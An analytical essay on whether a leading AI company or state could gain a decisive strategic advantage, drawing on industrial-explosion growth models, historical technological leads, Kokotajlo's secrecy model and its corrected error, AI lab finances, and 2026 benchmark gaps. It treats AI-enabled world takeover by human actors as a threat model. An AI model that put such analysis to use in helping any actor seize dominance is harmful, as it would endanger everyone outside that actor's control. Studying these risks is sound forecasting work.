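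Chips could also slow the industrial explosion. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chipmaking's complexity and long lead times might hold up everything else, by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, but he admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that his data might hide the problem inside a larger sector. The commenter has a point, because a component can be a tiny share of costs and still stop production if it is unavailable.

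Another commenter asked who would buy all this output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Someone replied that there is no limit to how expensive an arms race can get. That answer fits a contest for dominance better than ordinary economic growth.

Governments might also forbid or delay automation. Binder expects regulation to slow it but not stop it, because countries that allowed the robots would become vastly richer and at least one would allow them. If he is right, regulation could make one actor's dominance more likely. If two countries started with equal output and one held back for three years while the other doubled its output annually, the first would end up with an eighth of the other's production. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is fair for predicting the date of an industrial explosion,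 but a few years could determine which country is ahead.

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues that they are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. I think this is only half right. A sceptical economist could object that how quickly firms adopt machines and what voters let them do are economic and political questions, and that growth would rise much more gradually if automation took forty years rather than four.

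### Which doubling times does the evidence support?

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is, which seems right. If machines can do all the work of production at roughly the cost Binder assumes, there is good evidence that physical output could double every one to two years after a slower first doubling. A doubling time of four to eight months is more speculative because it relies on rearranging production in ways nobody has tried at scale. There are no production data to support anything shorter.

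At those better-supported speeds, a six-month lead gives an actor only 1.2 to 1.4 times its rival's output. A tenfold advantage would require a lead of more than three years at the fast end and nearly seven at the slow end, unless the leader reinvested more or found better technology.

Software is already improving faster. The length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every four months, and there is good but imprecise evidence that one laboratory has roughly doubled its pace. Progress would have to accelerate much more to reach monthly doublings, at which a six-month lead becomes a 64-fold gap. That acceleration depends on r staying above 1 after AI takes over the research, and no laboratory has yet automated enough of its research to measure this.

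## What does history show about technological leads?

A formula can convert a lead in time into a capability ratio, but it can't determine how large a ratio an actor needs to conquer everyone else. Kokotajlo turned to military history for that. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the most powerful state could have taken over the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier.

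### The 30-year claim

Kokotajlo put the claim in terms of Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and that the Axis powers in 1941 were perhaps 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them about a 15% chance of winning. His most important guess is that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. Nobody can replay these wars to check the ratings, and Kokotajlo admits he is not a historian.

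Some of his best evidence is naval. Iron-hulled steamships made the finest fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete about ten years later. He uses "obsolete" to mean something like one new ship being able to defeat all the old ones in the world combined. He thinks fighter planes built 30 years apart would be just as unequal, with the newer side winning until it ran out of ammunition. On land, small countries with better technology regularly defeated much larger empires during the colonial period.

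Sinking every rival fleet would not be enough to conquer the world. Rapid obsolescence can also hurt the leader. When Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought, it made its own older fleet obsolete along with everyone else's, so rivals could start building again from a nearly equal position.

Kokotajlo then scaled the claim to fit Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be 3 years or 0.3 years (less than four months), respectively. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* adds that a 30-year lead was probably not enough for much of history before industrialisation, which suggests that the necessary lead shrinks as technology speeds up. In the discussion below the review, Kokotajlo said it would be a "super cool confirmation" if someone found data showing that the necessary lead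 and the pace of technology change together. Without such data, we have only one rough point before industrialisation and one after, and many relationships other than a proportional one would fit them.

The scaling has another problem. At today's pace of growth, output only about doubles in 30 years, and twice the output wouldn't let a country conquer the world. So the claim must be about the quality of weapons, and it scales only if weapons also improve 10 to 100 times faster. Warships might not, because shipyards would probably speed up less than software.

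### Could the Germany of 1939 have beaten the world of 1910?

One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that the transplanted Germany would soon be unable to fight. In 1939 it didn't have enough fuel and ammunition stockpiled to finish conquering western Europe, and it relied on trade, including supplies from the Soviet Union until 1941. Tsarist Russia couldn't have provided the same goods, and the industry of 1910 couldn't have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality. The reader expected Europe to fall as fast as the German tanks could reach it, but only until they ran out of petrol. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could conquer western Europe before its own economy collapsed, or else reorganise its production for a year or two and then conquer the world. The reader still disagreed, and Kokotajlo conceded that the reader might be right.

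The objection weakens the example more than the claim. A country that had pulled 30 years ahead by 1910 would have built refineries and steelworks, because it couldn't have equipped a modern army without them, but it would not have acquired oil fields. A leader can be decades ahead in technology and still need other countries' raw materials, and advanced weapons may increase this dependence. According to the military historian Martin van Creveld, whom the reader cited, European armies before the First World War could live largely off the land and the equipment they captured. By 1914, guns and railways had become too specialised for that.

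The reader also suggested a real case, the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Most of the serious weapons there dated from the Soviet war that had ended in 1989, so the gap in technology was roughly 30 years. The Americans overthrew the government quickly, but the war ended in political defeat for them. This is consistent with the idea that a 30-year lead can defeat an army, but beating an army may leave the winner a long way from controlling even one country, let alone the world.

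### Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is the closest historical parallel to a continuous takeoff with a clear leader. It was also very slow. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that British output per head grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, up from 0.13% over the previous six centuries. At 0.48%, output per head takes about 145 years to double. Broadberry thinks Britain got ahead mainly because its economy rarely shrank.

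The United Kingdom's share of world manufacturing nevertheless rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 4.3% in 1800 and 22.9% in 1880, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. That is a twelvefold rise from 1750 but only a fivefold rise from 1800.

Davidson's article for Forethought bases its comparison on an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world GDP, a measure that includes farming and services. He suggests that a similar increase could take the United States from about a quarter of world output to about 70%. (If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. The share itself can't rise eightfold from a quarter.) The comparison is a bit generous to the leader, because Britain started from a tiny share when hardly anyone else was industrialising, which makes a large multiple much easier to achieve.

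Even in 1880, Britain made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. The United States and Germany together made slightly more than Britain did, and France and Russia made another 15% of the total. But Britain had a small population, and its lead per head was much larger. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how industrialised various countries were per head, on a scale where Britain in 1900 scores 100. Macmillan reproduces his figures, which include these:

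| | 1750 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 25 | 64 | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| United States | 4 | 14 | 21 | 38 | 69 | 126 |
| Germany | 8 | 9 | 15 | 25 | 52 | 85 |
| France | 9 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 39 | 59 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| India | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

These figures provide a rough test of the 30-year claim. In 1860, every other great power was less industrialised per head than Britain had been in 1830, so by this measure Britain was at least 30 years ahead of all of them. The United States didn't reach Britain's 1860 level until the 1890s, and France still hadn't reached it in 1913. Yet Britain didn't conquer the world in 1860, and it is hard to believe it could have.

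A defender of the claim could fairly reply that Bairoch measured industry, not weapons. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship in 1859, ahead of Britain. So a country can be decades ahead in industry while its rivals keep up in the few technologies that matter most in war. If the same is true of AI, a leader would need a long lead in the right capabilities, and its rivals could concentrate on preventing that lead.

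Kokotajlo thinks nobody took over because at least a few states were always near the frontier, and they kept each other in check. In his view, any of the great powers of 1910 could have seized all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others hadn't resisted.

### How leads eroded

From 1695 onwards, Britain tried to keep its technology at home with laws against exporting machinery and luring skilled workers abroad. By the 1780s these covered textiles, metalworking, and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses government records to show that the policy became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce.

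One emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, took his cutlery tools to Boston and wrote home in 1817 about his arrival. Customs officers asked how he had got out of England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line from a satirical poem, which said roughly that whoever imposes an oath is the one who makes it, and they laughed and dropped the matter. Parliament ended the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

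Some machines and mechanics got past the bans, but the gap was slow to close. On Bairoch's figures, Britain was 2.8 times as industrialised per head as Germany in 1830 and 4.3 times in 1860, so its lead was still growing in the decades when Parliament abandoned the bans. To industrialise, a follower also needs capital, railways and a trained workforce, which take much longer to build up.

In 1870 only Australia had a higher output per head than Britain, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). By the early twentieth century, the United States led. Broadberry attributes much of the American and German catch-up to workers leaving farming later than British workers had, which has little to do with stealing secrets. RAND puts more weight on Britain's failure to keep up when mass production replaced the smaller, more entrepreneurial firms of the early Industrial Revolution. Its review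 of great powers found that such failures were normal. If so, a leader can also lose its position because the next stage of technology requires different strengths.

A single weapon is easier to guard than a whole economy, but the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. Kokotajlo stresses that the Soviets still needed four more years despite this help, so a project can keep a lead of several years even after spies get in. But the United States didn't stop its main rival from building a bomb during its monopoly, and nuclear deterrence then protected both countries.

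How far this carries over to AI depends on whether copying speeds up along with everything else. In a world changing ten times as fast, a four-year delay would equal 40 years of ordinary progress. If copying also became ten times faster, the delay would be less than five months. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because the people and institutions involved will still be human. He isn't very confident, since AI might make spying easier.

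The best examples of followers catching up come from the twentieth century. As Forethought describes, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technologies developed elsewhere. By 2022, Japan and South Korea had closed most of the gap with the United States in output per head, and China had reached a little over a third of the American level. India was at roughly an eighth, so access to foreign technology isn't enough for a country to catch up.

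Catching up also took decades, and Japan and South Korea did it as American allies with access to American markets. A follower couldn't count on similar treatment from a leader that wanted to dominate it.

### Are the gains from each revolution more widely shared?

The economist Robin Hanson has used a longer stretch of history to argue that one actor is unlikely to capture most of the gains from AI. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 blog post, he describes long eras of steady growth separated by rare, sudden jumps to a faster rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering and every 900 years when they lived by farming, and that the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years.

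If AI sped up growth by as much as farming and industry did, which was 60- to 250-fold, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson's own range is a week to a month.) Those are speeds at which a short lead could mean an enormous capability ratio. But Hanson argues that early adopters of a new kind of growth have gained less over everyone else each time, for three reasons:

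1. Each doubling now contains fewer generations, so one group has less time to outbreed the others before they adopt the same innovation. With 25-year generations, a doubling took 10,000 generations for hunter-gatherers, 36 for farmers and less than one in the industrial era.
2. People have become better at sharing information. When an insight can't spread, it can change the world only if the people who have it displace everyone else.
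3. Economies have become more interdependent. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, because the region industrialised more or less as a unit.

AI could reverse the trend in generations. People can copy a program in minutes, so even a three-week doubling might contain thousands of generations. Hanson accepts that this reason is sensitive to generation times and considers the other two more robust. A commenter on his post replied that information about AI may not spread so easily. An AI company can keep its code on its own servers, where rivals can't take it apart as they could a plough or a steam engine.

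Hanson (2008), in *Friendly Teams*, adds the example of Doug Engelbart, a computing pioneer whose team set out to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing and email. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing anyone. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, as well as a few key insights. This is a good reason to doubt that a small human team could take over the world, but a laboratory with a million AI researchers might be able to make those improvements itself.

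Colonial conquest is harder to fit into Hanson's trend. On Bairoch's figures, Britain was 1.25 times as industrialised per head as China in 1750 and 38 times in 1913. Between 1750 and 1900, China's share of world manufacturing fell from 33% to 6%, and India and Pakistan's fell from 25% to less than 2%. The combined share of Europe and the United States rose from 23% to 86%. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that if we count Europe as one actor, its technological lead was almost a decisive strategic advantage.

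Hanson does say that Western Europe gained substantially on outsiders. Industrialisation therefore looked "widely shared" in Germany but not at all in India. A country that falls behind in AI can take little comfort from this comparison unless there is some reason to expect it to end up in Germany's position instead of India's.

### How much can so few cases support?

Hanson's series has reasonable data for only two transitions, the rise of farming and the rise of industry, and he calls the earlier ones "very speculative". Nobody has measured the first movers' gains on a common scale, so the claim that these gains keep shrinking is based on informal comparisons between very different events.

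Yudkowsky's main objection was that a pattern may stop holding when its causes change. All past technological progress came from people thinking at human speed, so its trends may be a poor guide to a world where machines do the thinking. Hanson replied that economists' work on growth and innovation identifies features that the transitions share, whatever their details. Even so, he saw a 25–50% chance that his series would not continue roughly as before, which makes the pattern modest evidence even by his own estimate.

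In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo noticed that his revised model seemed to contradict his view of history, and said he was confused about how to reconcile the two. In the model, faster progress makes long leads hard to keep. Yet he believes that rapid takeovers have happened many times, that power has become more concentrated, and that one man could fairly easily have ended up ruling the world in the twentieth century.

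The colonial cases are good evidence that an industrial society can conquer a much more populous one that hasn't industrialised. They are much weaker evidence that a leader can gain a similar lead over rivals who are also industrialising. No great power did so in the two centuries before AGI became a serious prospect. But the same half-dozen states were competing for most of that time, so their failure to dominate one another is closer to one observation than to many.

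## Can a project keep its lead by withholding what it discovers?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leading AI project could keep its discoveries to itself for several years while still using everyone else's, and that this could widen its lead. He reasoned that an AI company has far fewer people to watch than Britain, which couldn't guard every workshop and mechanic in the country.

### How secrecy can widen a lead

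In Kokotajlo's model, several projects discover ideas, and each decides whether to publish or withhold what it finds. A project can use its own secret ideas and all published ones. The more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones.

Published ideas help every project equally, so the gap between two projects depends only on their secrets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and each of 20 rivals has 50. Every project finds one new idea a year for every ten it can use, so the leader finds 110 and each rival finds 105. Together the rivals find 2,100, about 19 times as many as the leader. But if everyone withholds their discoveries, each rival ends the year with 1,155 usable ideas and the leader with 1,210, so the leader's advantage over each rival grows from 50 ideas to 55.

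The leader would do even better if its rivals published their new ideas and it didn't. It would gain all 2,100 of their ideas while they gained none of its 110, so its lead would grow to 160.

In response to the premise that no single project can produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, Kokotajlo argued that a project only needs more usable ideas than each rival has separately.

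The rivals could respond by pooling their secrets and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo doubted they would manage it, because he thought AI progress came largely from rare, talented people talking face to face, which a coalition can't share as easily as ordinary goods. A large coalition also has more people who might leak its secrets than the leader does. And if a coalition did keep its secrets, it would in effect be another project that might come to dominate. Christiano gave more weight to computing power, energy, data and other software as sources of progress, and a coalition can buy and share these like ordinary goods.

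Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies "going quiet" early in the takeoff, backed by huge investments or government money. The leader starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut the lead to six months. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years of progress at that era's pace. (Kokotajlo wrote 15 to 150, which doesn't match his own speeds.) Only the upper part of that range reaches the 30-year lead he thought would be decisive. His estimate of a 30% or greater chance of a decisive strategic advantage rested on this scenario.

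### The mistake

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. None of the commenters who criticized this part of his argument had noticed the error.

Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, so they need three years to catch up. If progress then becomes ten times as fast, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year and catch up in 0.3 years. The same 300 ideas now give the project a lead only one-tenth as long.

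Kokotajlo argued that the lead needed for domination would shrink too, from 30 years to three. That may be right, but 30 years at 100 ideas a year and three years at 1,000 a year both come to 3,000 ideas. The project with a 300-idea lead has a tenth of what it needs both before and after the speed-up. Kokotajlo shortened the required lead but assumed that the project's existing lead would stay at three years.

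His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists other forces that affect a lead. Lost sales and leaks shorten it. Secret technology, lobbying for rules that hold back competitors, and the leader's appeal to talented staff and investors lengthen it. Snowball effects, such as getting more data from more users, may lengthen it too. Given these forces, the leader seemed more likely to gain ground than lose it. The correction adds a large force against the leader. If a project produces only a small share of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been in the twentieth century to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one.

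### When everyone keeps secrets, and when most ideas are public

How fast the lead in time shrinks depends on where the leader's new ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project withholds everything. If most ideas are public, a strong wind also pushes both cars, and the second car needs less and less time to cover the distance between them.

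We can write this as an equation. Let A be the number of ideas a project can use, a the rate at which its own secret research adds to them, and W the flow of published ideas, which is the same for everyone:

dA/dt = aA + W

Subtracting the follower's equation from the leader's removes W. The lead in ideas, D, therefore grows at

dD/dt = aD.

So the lead in ideas grows only as fast as secret research allows, however fast the public pool is growing. Suppose the leader starts with 2,000 ideas and the follower with 1,000, and the leader's total doubles every year. After three years the two cases look like this:

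| | Start | All ideas secret | 90% of the leader's new ideas public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's ideas | 2,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Follower's ideas | 1,000 | 8,000 | 14,800 |
| Lead in ideas | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,200 |
| Capability ratio | 2 | 2 | 1.08 |

With full secrecy, the leader stays one year ahead throughout. In the mostly public case, its lead starts at about seven months, because published ideas are already helping the follower catch up, and falls to less than six weeks. By then the leader has slightly more secrets than at the start, but they are small compared with what either project knows.

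### What survives the correction

A commenter suggested that the flaw changed some details but not the main claim. Kokotajlo agreed that a slow takeoff could still give someone a decisive strategic advantage. But he thought his argument now supported almost the opposite conclusion, because this effect works against any one project more strongly when progress is more widely spread. He still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough, and that such leads are reasonably common today.

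He also thought that if a single corporation did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough. He gave no calculation, but we can make a rough one with the model. Suppose one firm makes 30% of all discoveries and withholds them, while everyone else publishes. In the long run, a rival can use 70 ideas for every 100 the firm can use. The capability ratio therefore settles at about 1.43, a lead of about half a doubling time, or six months if ideas double every year. With 10% of discoveries, the ratio would be 1.11 and the lead less than two months.

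A 43% lead in ideas over everyone else doesn't sound like enough to take over the world, unless a few of the secret ideas matter far more than the rest. The firm's lead is larger if its rivals are secretive too. If seven firms split the other 70% of research equally and also publish nothing, the leader gains three times as many ideas as any of them. So the 30% figure is plausible if companies keep their research secret, but hard to believe if they publish it.

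The leader's stock of secrets may also grow as research speeds up. The example held it at 300, but if a secret always takes two years to leak, however fast research goes, a project that makes 100 discoveries a year has about 200 secrets at any time, and one that makes 1,000 a year has about 2,000. When a commenter raised this possibility, Kokotajlo agreed and said that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations. He was unsure whether slow leaks would be enough to offset the automatic shrinking of the lead.

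Another commenter asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo thought it might, and called his model "a bit janky" in this respect. If 3,000 extra ideas are decisive no matter how many ideas everyone else has, the leader can gain a decisive advantage even as its lead in time shrinks. The leader goes from 1,000 extra ideas to 3,000 in about 19 months in the table's fully secret case, and in nearly 16 years in the mostly public case. The original argument therefore holds on this measure only if the leader does much of the relevant research itself. An extra 1,000 ideas are also probably worth less against a rival with 14,800 than against one with 1,000.

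Ideas also differ in which capabilities they improve. One commenter distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from an overwhelming advantage in a single important one. Projects will concentrate on different capabilities, and each capability may improve in a burst while the easy discoveries last. Kokotajlo replied that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, these bursts might average out, leaving the projects fairly evenly matched. The bursts might not average out if one capability is enough.

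### Can a project afford not to sell?

Christiano also argued that a project that sold nothing would fall behind competitors that sold their technology, even if Kokotajlo had measured its lead correctly. Companies charge others to use their technology and spend the money on developing more. A project that sells nothing has less to spend on chips, energy and other companies' technology. Ambitious AI projects could avoid trading in 2019 because they had little of value to sell. Christiano expected that once they had something valuable to sell, the ones that traded would progress "radically faster".

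A project that withholds its technology could quickly be outspent by one that sells it. Suppose two projects each spend $10 billion a year. One sells its technology and doubles its budget annually, while the other relies on a fixed grant from its backers. After three years the first is spending $80 billion a year and the second still $10 billion, so the second would have to get eight times as much from each dollar to keep up.

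Kokotajlo accepted that a project that withholds its discoveries loses in the long run, but thought it might need only a few years. His example was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year. He expected that a company with astounding technology would easily find rich investors to cover its losses. Those investors might not be able to keep doing so in an economy growing at takeoff speeds, because people who could afford to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor three years later. Investors who also owned shares in companies that were selling their technology would get richer along with everyone else, but they might then prefer to put their money into those companies.

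A commenter pointed out that if AI research absorbed a tenth of the economy's output, even Google couldn't fund a leading project for long without revenue. Kokotajlo suggested that AI might speed up AI research well before it much affected the wider economy, which would keep the cost of research lower. The commenter thought this was possible if progress depended mainly on insights rather than computing power, and if the leading projects were willing to forgo short-term profits, which seemed unlikely.

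### What the laboratories' accounts show

Investors have been willing to fund far larger losses than DeepMind's. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company still expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 45 times what DeepMind was losing each year.

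But these investors are paying for sales growth. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. If it stopped selling in 2027 and changed nothing else, it would need $145 billion in outside funding that year instead of $40 billion. In practice it could save some of that money, or move the chips that now serve customers to research. Even so, in early December OpenAI was still struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and had given investors more time. Investors might give more to a project that looked close to dominating the world, but a company could hardly advertise that without alarming governments.

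Anthropic needs investors less to cover its running costs because its revenue from customers now covers them. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company earned $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. In early 2025 it had spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar it earned, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In November Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising another $93.5 billion before fees.

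With about $225 billion, Anthropic could have paid for computing at its second-quarter rate for ten years without selling anything. But it has promised to spend much more than that. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70%, or $441 billion, nearly twice its cash. If those payments were spread evenly over five years, which is an arbitrary assumption, the money would last about two and a half years even if the company paid for nothing else. Although running a business this way would ordinarily be reckless, two and a half years might be long enough to matter in a takeoff, so the accounts don't rule out Kokotajlo's scenario of companies going quiet.

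Leading laboratories now depend heavily on what they buy. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI's planned spending on computing rose by more than $250 billion between February and July. Christiano's picture of AI progress, in which projects need a great deal from the rest of the economy, fits these laboratories better than Kokotajlo's picture of a few talented people talking to each other.

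### Selling the service and keeping the method

A company can sell access to its technology while keeping the technology itself secret. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that Google sells access to its search engine without revealing its algorithms, and that an AI company could do the same, perhaps with controls to stop customers from using the service for AI research. Kokotajlo liked the idea. OpenAI and Anthropic now make money in roughly this way, by charging customers to use models that run on computers the customers don't control.

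This is the best reply to Christiano's objection, because the company gets the revenue and still withholds the ideas. But if rivals can use the service, or buy from firms that do, their own work speeds up too, and they may learn something from the outputs. A company could limit this by selling an older model and keeping its best one for its own research.

A company that holds back its best model can lose revenue when competitors are close. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but grew by 45% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and other competitors. One quarter is weak evidence, and some people attributed the slowdown to seasonal effects. But if customers do switch that quickly, a laboratory can't sell a clearly inferior model for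 long without losing income. A leader whose older model was still better than anything its rivals sold wouldn't have this problem, so withholding works best for a company that is already well ahead.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't do this. A company with such a plan can pay for its chips with sales while keeping the most valuable use of its AI in-house.

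Christiano also argued that if secret technology really made a company far more productive than everyone else, the company could take over the world simply by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted this because a company that grew so large would attract attention, and governments would tax or nationalise it, or competitors would copy it.

### Paying for secrecy with taxes

A government could avoid the problem of lost sales. Kokotajlo suggested that it could tax an economy that was growing quickly thanks to publicly available AI, and spend the revenue on a project that published nothing. The project could use all the public ideas as well as its own. Its budget would rise with the economy, so companies that sold their technology couldn't outgrow it as easily as they could outgrow a privately funded project.

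A large state could easily raise these sums. A tax of 1% on the US economy, which is about $30 trillion, would raise about $300 billion a year, more than six times the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. Christiano accepts that a major state could pull ahead in this way, but he doubts that a company could.

However, secrecy would prevent the project's discoveries from making the rest of the state's economy more productive, so a rival state that put similar discoveries to general use might grow faster and eventually have more to tax. The government would also have to leave private laboratories free enough to keep publishing the ideas it relies on. A rival state could also fund its own secret project. If both governments withheld everything and neither relied much on public research, the follower would stay the same length of time behind.

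## How long are AI leads today, and can followers copy their way back?

The size of an AI lead today depends on which leader and follower we compare. The most useful measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Dividing the gap between two models' scores by 14 therefore gives a rough estimate of the lead in years.

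### The leading laboratories

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that five-point gap equals a little over four months.

Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two as the top models on the index. Developing a model takes much longer than eight days, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on Astra by the time Fable 5.2 came out. The gap between the companies was therefore much smaller than the four-month gap between published models.

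The scores are also imprecise. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, not 169. The three-point difference corresponds to about two and a half months, more than half of Fable 5.2's apparent lead.

No laboratory has stayed in front for long. Globaia counts 12 times the record has passed between laboratories since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about once every three to four months. The leader also depends on the subject. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a test of commercially valuable work such as chip design and finance, but the model came second on the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing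 company.

Other American companies are further behind. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 with a score of 156.2, which OpenAI had reached in early February. Meta's best model that month scored a point lower than Grok 4.6.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model to set a record on the index since 2023 has been American. Using data up to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

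Epoch's later scores let us extend the comparison to August 2026. This table takes each Chinese model that beat all earlier Chinese models on the index in 2026, and finds the first American model to have reached the same score:

| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Score | First American model to reach it | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
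| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

The average lead is about five and a half months. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored higher than anything xAI or Meta had released by mid-August, so the best Chinese developer was ahead of some large American ones.

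These lags are probably slight underestimates. Companies release models in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between two American records. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counting from the record just above understates the lag, and counting from the one just below overstates it. A third method counts from a smooth line drawn through the records. The choice hardly matters for Kimi K3, which was 4.4, 5.3 and 5.1 months behind by the three methods respectively. It matters much more for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, which was one, four and two months behind on Epoch's current scores.

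Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones since January. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, a follower would need almost seven months to gain 8 points. The four-month figure, which is how long the leaders took to gain them, is probably lower because the record had just risen unusually fast, by more than 11 points between October 2025 and late April 2026. Seven months is the better measure of the lead, because a lead is the time the follower still needs to make up the gap.

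Other measures give quite different impressions. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A percentage gap on a test with a maximum score is a poor guide to how long catching up would take, because the last few points may be the hardest to get. In July, analysts suggested that Kimi K3 could narrow the gap to weeks (Shen, 2026).

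A few days later, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models about seven months behind on reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A follower can be close on average but far behind in a capability that matters in a conflict.

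A model that lags behind can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a later Chinese open-weight model, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Even a leader with much better AI would have to defend itself against attacks like these.

### What companies keep to themselves

Public scores cover only models that outsiders can test. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public. Even a released model may be better than its score. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the system's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks to an older, weaker model.

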